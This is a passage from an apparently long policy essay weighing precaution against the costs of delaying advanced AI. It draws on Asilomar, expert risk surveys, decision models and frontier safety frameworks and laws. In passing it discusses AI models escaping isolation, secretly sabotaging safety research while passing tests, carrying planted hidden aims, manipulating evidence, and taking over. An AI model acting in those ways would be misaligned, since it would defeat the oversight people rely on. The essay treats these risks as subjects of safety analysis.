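- **Moderate risk:** gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes from drifting out, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
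- **High risk:** air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and thoroughly tested bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory.

They deferred some experiments altogether, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They said the risk ratings were interim and should be raised or lowered with experience, and they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning.

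The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued American guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976, and relaxing them took a long struggle. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* recalls a spoof Vatican telegram from December 1978 celebrating the revised rules with the words "Habemus regimen recombinatum". According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), a further revision in January 1980 lowered the containment required for some experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies.

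*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that careful controls need not sacrifice progress, and quotes Berg's 2008 statement that none of the countless experiments since had endangered public health. That record doesn't show whether the containment worked or the experiments were harmless all along. Biologists needed direct tests to find out. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria in a high-security laboratory. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself.

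Biologists could collect such evidence safely for several reasons. They worked with small cultures, so an accident would probably have started with one infected worker. When smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973, health officials traced the contacts and two people died. Biologists could also use a weakened strain, which gave protection if the physical barriers failed, and measure how well it survived outside the laboratory. Bacteria don't plan an escape or behave differently during a test. K-12 changed little between 1975 and 1980, so five years of results still applied to it.

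AI developers can copy part of this method by starting a new model in isolation and widening its access as evidence comes in. But a configuration error has already connected Claude models to the open internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated, and a more capable model might escape isolation on its own. The Asilomar rules could also loosen as biologists learned more about the same bacteria. Each new AI model is different from the last, and a graded rule for AI has to tighten as the models become more capable.

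The organisers at Asilomar also set aside biological warfare and the question of whether the research should happen at all. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for handling accidents but offers little guidance on misuse.

### How far apart the experts are

AI researchers disagree about the danger far more than biologists did in 1975. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

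Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 percent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate" in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 percent, but said such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

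The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would bring people's forecasts closer together. In 2022 it recruited 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and spent months exchanging arguments. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning and accurate predictions of what other participants would say. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues report that the two groups hardly converged. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

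Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and the median expert in about 2030, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations about AI progress, but people who did better on the short-range questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

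The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues report that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong, and about how much evidence someone needs before expecting a radical break with the past. Nuclear experts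 had a similar dispute, although they agreed on how a reactor works.

### Christiano and Amodei

Christiano long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. In a November 2026 interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" at full speed, which works out to an average risk of about 21 percent a year.

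Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his estimate of a risk above 10 percent implies a chance above 30 percent that people would lose control once they had built it. Someone can reject his conclusion by disputing either the speed or the chance of losing control.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to treating the risk from AI as a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks depend on how people build and govern AI, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

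The two statements are compatible because Christiano is estimating what will happen, while Amodei is describing what could happen if people choose well. Applying the graded rule requires an estimate of what will happen. A developer who says that the risk can be made very small has not yet given a reason to believe it is small now, and Amodei's commitment to stop would be more useful if he said what evidence would trigger it.

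Other critics think the whole discussion is too speculative. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They would rather study how companies are building AI into society now. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out the preprints and blog posts where much of the debate takes place, so it missed many of the better arguments. They may be right about the papers they read, but the graded rule requires a strong case for safety, and showing that the arguments for danger are weak does not provide one.

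### What would change their minds

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a very slow way to settle this. If one estimate of the yearly risk of an AI takeover is 10 percent and another is 1 percent, a year without a takeover favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 31 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. The world's reactors provide more than 400 reactor-years of experience every year, but each year provides only one observation of whether AI takes over, because there is only one world to observe.

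Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at above 50 percent, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though by next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry at about human speed.

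These predictions are useful, but they are mainly about timing. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Slow AI progress in 2027 would not settle that disagreement.

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative short-term questions was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the worried and sceptical groups, or 1 percentage point out of 20. Worried participants already expected such abilities, and many sceptics thought people could cope with them.

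Evidence about control would probably change people's views more. Sceptics should worry if investigators found that a model had secretly sabotaged safety research for several months, especially if it had passed its tests. Worried researchers should relax somewhat if auditors could reliably find hidden aims that another team had planted in capable models. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, three of four teams found such an aim, and the team that failed lacked access to the model's weights and training data. Repeating the experiment with stronger models, and with models that know about the auditors' methods, would provide direct evidence of the kind biologists got from the mouse experiments.

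## The costs and dangers of waiting

Drug regulators hold back new medicines until manufacturers have tested them. This saves some patients from harmful drugs, while others die waiting for a drug that would have cured them. Sunstein uses such cases to show why strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that might cause serious harm, forbid every option, since approving a drug and delaying it might both cause serious harm.

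Sunstein thinks people overlook the dangers of waiting because they apply the precautionary principle only to the dangers they have in mind. Journalists can name the victims of a bad drug, but hardly anyone knows which patients a delayed drug would have saved.

The graded rule avoids this paralysis because a developer who waits doesn't have to prove anything. This exemption needs a justification, because waiting can also do serious harm.

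### What a delay could cost

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year. If more capable models would eventually prevent 1 percent of these deaths, delaying the models by a month would lead to about 52,000 more deaths. Bostrom expects far more from superintelligence, including cures for all diseases and for ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The delay to patients might be shorter than the delay to the models, since new treatments also have to go through long clinical trials.

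Advanced AI might also help people avoid wars or counter new bioweapons. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) separates two kinds of risk that a slowdown affects differently. State risk builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however slowly developers make it. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the time to make the models safer. Where developers stop matters a lot, because a year with harmless models adds much less state risk than a year with dangerous ones.

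Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and society would have had less practice with weaker systems. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where outsiders would see less of it. A pause that came too early might look pointless and discredit later ones. Strict enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus, which could push society toward totalitarianism.

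Several of these are arguments for designing a pause well. An agreement that also limited chip production would leave a smaller stockpile, and controlling nuclear material has not made governments totalitarian. Some of the hazards are also unlikely to occur together at full strength. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), the LessWrong user wolajacy argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. But a large stockpile of chips will build up only if investors keep paying for them, and that stockpile would make restarting easy.

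### Whether the two sides are symmetrical

Defenders of precaution reply that the graded rule is about irreversible catastrophe. Human extinction would be permanent, but a government that waits a year too long can still end the delay.

That is true of civilisation but not of the people who die during the year. The 62 million people who die in a year are about 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion. So even if a new model would end all death the day it arrived, waiting a year would save more of the people now alive than it would lose, as long as it cut the probability of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

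Permanent stagnation is a harder case. Philosophers who care about the distant future often count the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. If waiting could lead to that loss, both scaling and waiting risk irreversible harm.

A delay becomes permanent only if each generation renews it or something takes the choice away. Bostrom describes how either could happen. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. Officials might also procrastinate. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, each generation of them may choose to wait again. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

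The risks of scaling and waiting differ only in degree. One bad capability step could cause extinction, while stagnation would take a long series of decisions, most of which people could reverse. This difference justifies asking for more evidence before a capability step than before a delay. It doesn't justify a risk limit so low that no developer could ever meet it, because that would be a permanent ban.

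### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversibility matters even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. They considered wild land that people could develop now or later. Development would destroy the land for good, while preserving it would leave both choices open. If people may learn more about the land's value in the meantime, developing it now has an extra disadvantage, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

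Suppose, with invented numbers, that people could use a model for two periods. If the model is safe, it brings benefits of $10 billion in each period. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it at all brings no benefit and causes $100 billion of irreversible damage. Using it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or $8 billion, so a developer choosing between now and never would go ahead. But if one period of research would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting is better. The developer gives up the first period's benefits but avoids all the damage, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or $9 billion.

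| Situation | Use now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Research reveals whether the model is dangerous | $8 billion | $9 billion |
| Research catches only 80 percent of dangerous models | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| Waiting reveals nothing | $8 billion | $0 |
| Research works, but damage from use stops at $10 billion if the developer withdraws the model | $17 billion | $9 billion |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row. In the second, the research catches 80 percent of dangerous models, but it would have to catch more than 90 percent to make the wait worthwhile. In the third, a developer that waits learns nothing and has only one period of benefits left, so it never uses the model. In the last, the developer can try the model now and withdraw it if it turns out badly.

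*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later if people discover the technology is too dangerous. But in that model people learn both by waiting and by doing, and learning by doing complicates the argument.

### When only building it would tell

If nobody can learn whether a system is dangerous without building it, waiting brings no information and so has no option value. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the blogger and chartered engineer prof serious (2026) worries that rules based on speculative harms will block the experiments people need to understand the risk. The post recommends watching closely and intervening quickly when there is evidence of harm. That approach suits harms that start small and can be reversed, but it would work poorly against an AI takeover, where the first clear evidence might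 come too late to act on.

Economic models suggest that the best pace for adopting a risky technology depends on how society learns about the risks. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might also prove harmful. As Joshua Gans summarises their result, adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement may even justify slower adoption. Gans instead assumed that people learn from adoption itself, and found that this generally favours adopting faster.

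Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the finished system, because they can then test it in a restricted setting and use its abilities to speed up safety research. In one version of Bostrom's model, safety improves very quickly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it.

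A late pause teaches developers the most, but only if they survive it, so this plan depends on the system being fairly safe while development is paused. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives reason to doubt that, using illustrative numbers based on judgements from the AI Futures Project's scenario. If development continues at full speed for 18 months, the risk of catastrophe rises from about 0.5 percent a month to a rate that would mean a 70 percent chance within one month. Half of that final rate is state risk, which continues during a pause, so developers who paused at the end would still face a chance of about 45 percent in the first month. Waiting near the start adds little risk in this scenario, because the first model isn't very dangerous.

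The best compromise for a graded rule is probably to pause several times, at capability levels where models are strong enough that people can learn from them but still weak enough to contain.

### How long the models say to wait

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, considering only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

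The 97 percent figure isn't a recommendation, and it falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. The calculation also treats a small chance of an enormous lifespan as equivalent to a large chance of an ordinary one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and later versions of the model account for this reluctance.

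Once people can also choose when to launch, the best time to do so depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes the launch. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at launch is *p*, a year of safety research removes a share *g* of that risk, and each person has a chance *m* of dying from something else during the year. Waiting a year lowers the launch risk by *gp*, but it also gives each person a chance of about *m*(1 − *p*) of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. People should therefore launch when *p* has fallen to about *m*/(*m* + *g*).

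Bostrom sets *m*, the annual risk of death, at 2.5 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 40 more years if the risk stays constant. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, people should launch once that risk is slightly below 20 percent. If the risk starts at exactly 20 percent, they should wait eight months.

That mortality rate is too high to use for a short delay. It implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own daily figure. Actual deaths are lower because most people now alive are not yet old. With the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent, the best delay rises from eight months to around a decade, even if future generations are given no weight.

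Counting future generations lengthens the wait again. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder compares the risk from AI with the background risk of human extinction from other causes. In one example, the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, so waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk is down to about 1 percent.

| Rule for launching | Yearly risk of waiting | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait, starting from 20 percent |
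|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, people alive today | 2.5 percent | 19 percent | 8 months |
| The same, with the actual death rate | 0.8 percent | 6 percent | about 11 years |
| Binder, survival of humanity | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | about 29 years |
| Graded rule, limit of 1 in 1,000 | Not considered | 0.1 percent | about 50 years |

The second row slightly overstates the wait, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. In the last row, the graded rule requires waiting 21 years longer than Binder's rule does. The extra wait lowers the AI risk by less than 1 percentage point but adds about 2 points of background risk. With safety improving this slowly, a limit of 1 in 1,000 that ignores the danger of delay would make humanity less likely to survive.

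The result changes if safety improves faster. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, research removes 8.3 percent of the later danger each month, or about 65 percent a year. At that rate, developers would cut the risk from 20 percent to 1 in 1,000 in about five years, and under Binder's rule they would also launch at about that level. It is doubtful that research could stay that productive for five years, since the 8.3 percent figure comes from a scenario lasting 18 months. A regulator choosing the limit should therefore consider how quickly safety research is progressing as well as how bad the catastrophe would be.

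Bostrom's waiting times also vary a good deal with other assumptions. For an initial risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 14 years. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait rises to 76 years, because the centuries of extra life lose most of their value. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it drops to 27 years. Long waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety doesn't improve at all, in the basic model it is best to launch immediately at a risk of 95 percent and never to launch at 99 percent.

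In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people have more reason to hurry, and Häggström, at 58, is older than most of the people who would share the risk. But Bostrom acknowledges that older people may care about more than their own lifespans. He also leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and he doesn't think his results support any particular policy by themselves.

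### Growth, spending and speed

In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best choice depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

A simpler, one-off gamble illustrates the effect. Suppose people value a year of life at six times a year's income. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, a hundredfold rise would justify up to a 43 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, no rise would justify a risk above 14 percent. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality, so the case for hurrying depends more on medical gains than on higher incomes.

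In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what safety is worth to people alive today. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. A costly delay can therefore be worthwhile even if we count only people alive today, provided it removes the risk.

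Waiting may not make AI safer, because time helps only if somebody uses it for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More speed gives a firm a better chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making it safe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole moves faster and the result is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In the model, consolidation, limits on resources and binding commitments can help in some circumstances.

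Developers can also reduce risk without slowing down. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety, and faces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety, most heavily at the start, can lower that chance to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Gan's numbers come from a scenario, and a 51 percent risk would still be appalling. But this shift requires less sacrifice than waiting, so a developer that has not yet made it should probably do so first.

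### Too much regulation or too little

Two posts from November 2026 disagree about which mistake would be worse. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She says badly designed rules will often slow AI down by accident, which is also a small harm by comparison. She thinks people who stopped AI development would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, and that fear of this is a poor reason to refuse to stop.

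wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and argues that now may be the best chance anyone will get. In this account, AI progress depends on steady improvements in chips, known as Moore's law, and on a huge rise in investment, which would be difficult to restart after a pause.

They disagree mainly about how likely a pause is to become permanent and how bad that would be. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and permanent stagnation would be half as bad as extinction. Ignoring the harm from a temporary delay, the pause would be worthwhile if it created less than a 20 percent chance of permanent stagnation. Grace would put the chance well below 20 percent.

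Grace is more convincing than wolajacy on whether a pause would be permanent. Even on wolajacy's account, chips would keep improving after investors left, making it cheaper to restart each year. Researchers would also remember how to build the models, and the hope of curing diseases would give people a strong reason to resume. A pause could still last much longer than anyone intended, as the slump in US nuclear construction did after orders stopped in the 1970s. Grace is less convincing in calling the stakes minuscule. They are small compared with extinction, but an unnecessary delay of 20 years could deprive hundreds of millions of people of a treatment that would have saved them.

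## The rule in company policies and law, and the pressure of competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, was close to the graded rule. Eleven other companies later published similar frontier safety frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the part of its policy that most resembled the rule, largely because it did not expect its competitors to accept the same limits.

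### The policy of 2023

The first version set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and matched them to increasingly strict sets of safeguards against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in as it learned more.

Anthropic also committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. But according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The text gave the example of a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception considerably,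 letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the commitment to pause was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

The second version was closer to the graded rule in one respect, because staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the next threshold, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance. Other changes loosened the policy. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the interval between full assessments grew from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that criminals were more likely to trick a model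 into helping them. That may be right, but a company isn't firmly bound by a standard it can revise just before having to meet it.

The policy still changed what companies did. To comply with ASL-3, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers about biological and chemical weapons, and found that it could afford them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's release.

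### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy as version 3.0. The first was that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

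Under the graded rule, this kind of ambiguity is enough to stop a developer. Anthropic responded cautiously by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and an uncertain result persuaded hardly anyone.

The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that a single company might not be able to build the safeguards required at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

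Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations preserve much of the graded rule, because a developer whose models reach a threshold should make a "strong argument" that they won't cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations alone. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, keeps this division. The gap is widest for models that can automate AI research:

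| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft by outsiders | Ambitious security research, and internal testers who find more ways round its safeguards than its outside bug hunters do | Even groups backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Misuse by staff | Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour | Even insiders with the most access won't get significant help in causing one |
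| Models with dangerous aims | Systematic assessments of how its models behave, including tests of its own auditing methods | Training has not given the models dangerous goals, or they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

Anthropic could complete every activity in the middle column and still have a dangerous model. The right-hand column lists conclusions that a developer has to support with evidence. Anthropic adds that reviewers at this stage should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence.

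Version 3.0 also raised the threshold. Under the previous policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold would be met when AI compressed two years of progress into one.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic had trouble defining that threshold and revised it in both April and July. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

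Doubling the speed means fitting two years' progress into one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make training 9 times more effective each year, progress at double speed would make it 81 times more effective in a year. The speed must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. The threshold would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stayed the same, however much of the work the tools were doing.

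In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the second condition, and it disclosed this in a filing for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

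Counting expected acceleration is a sensible precaution. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so a company that waited for the scores would decide only after doing the research that worried it. The case was also close, since METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the August risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

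Outsiders can't check a forecast. Anthropic had kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't specify which models it refers to or how much faster progress is expected to become.

Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. It had already finished one of its planned measures, an automated system for attacking its own biological and chemical safeguards, on 6 October (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Three weeks after the filing, it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, possibly longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but presented the delay as voluntary. A developer bound by the graded rule would have needed a strong argument before going further.

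### The share offering and its critics

On 18 November a large group of academics, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and Sheldon Glashow, one of the physicists who had examined the danger from strangelets. Their aims differ, since leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI to advance faster.

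Two of the signatories, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, lead the Future of Life Institute and went further in its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". Aguirre said it should immediately stop trying to automate AI research and should push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. The institute also quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

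Anthropic announced the February revision and explained it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word fits the November decision better, because Zinner found no announcement of that decision outside the filing. Anthropic did weaken its commitments for the future, though Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any safeguard it already had.

The offering does give Anthropic a strong financial reason to continue. At the prices in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares would sell for $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research, and that it would not slow down alone. The six-week delay a month after that filing is slight evidence against the second part of this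 interpretation.

### Other developers' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. An internal group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

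OpenAI also makes an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's present position, because OpenAI starts from the stricter standard and needs a reason to leave it. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and adopts a stricter one only if others do so or it has a clear lead.

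Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, relies more on safety cases. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews its own safety case before releasing the model. The company has extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to the graded rule. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine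 that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it applies to development as well as release. But each developer writes its own criteria, so two companies could sign the same code and tolerate very different risks. The one with the laxer criteria would find it easier to comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Its strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and explain how they review catastrophic risks before they release a model or use it extensively themselves. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people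 or does more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require a developer to stop when the risk of a catastrophe reaches a particular level.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition, largely follows California's law, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

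The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The numbers in them determine which companies and what size of harm the rules cover.

SB 53 also unintentionally gives companies a legal reason to promise less, because a company that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can go further than the law requires without adding to its liability, and Anthropic can revise the policy more freely.

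### The argument from competition

Anthropic's case for dropping the pause has these steps:

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do together.
2. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the others will soon build equally capable models.
3. The developers with the weakest safeguards will then set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest.
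4. A lone pause can therefore make the world less safe.
5. A developer should therefore judge a step by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist anyway, and not by its absolute risk.

The first premise is true. Whether the second is true depends on how far ahead the developer is. A developer with a one-year lead would lose only half of it by pausing for six months, while one that is level with three others would fall behind at once.

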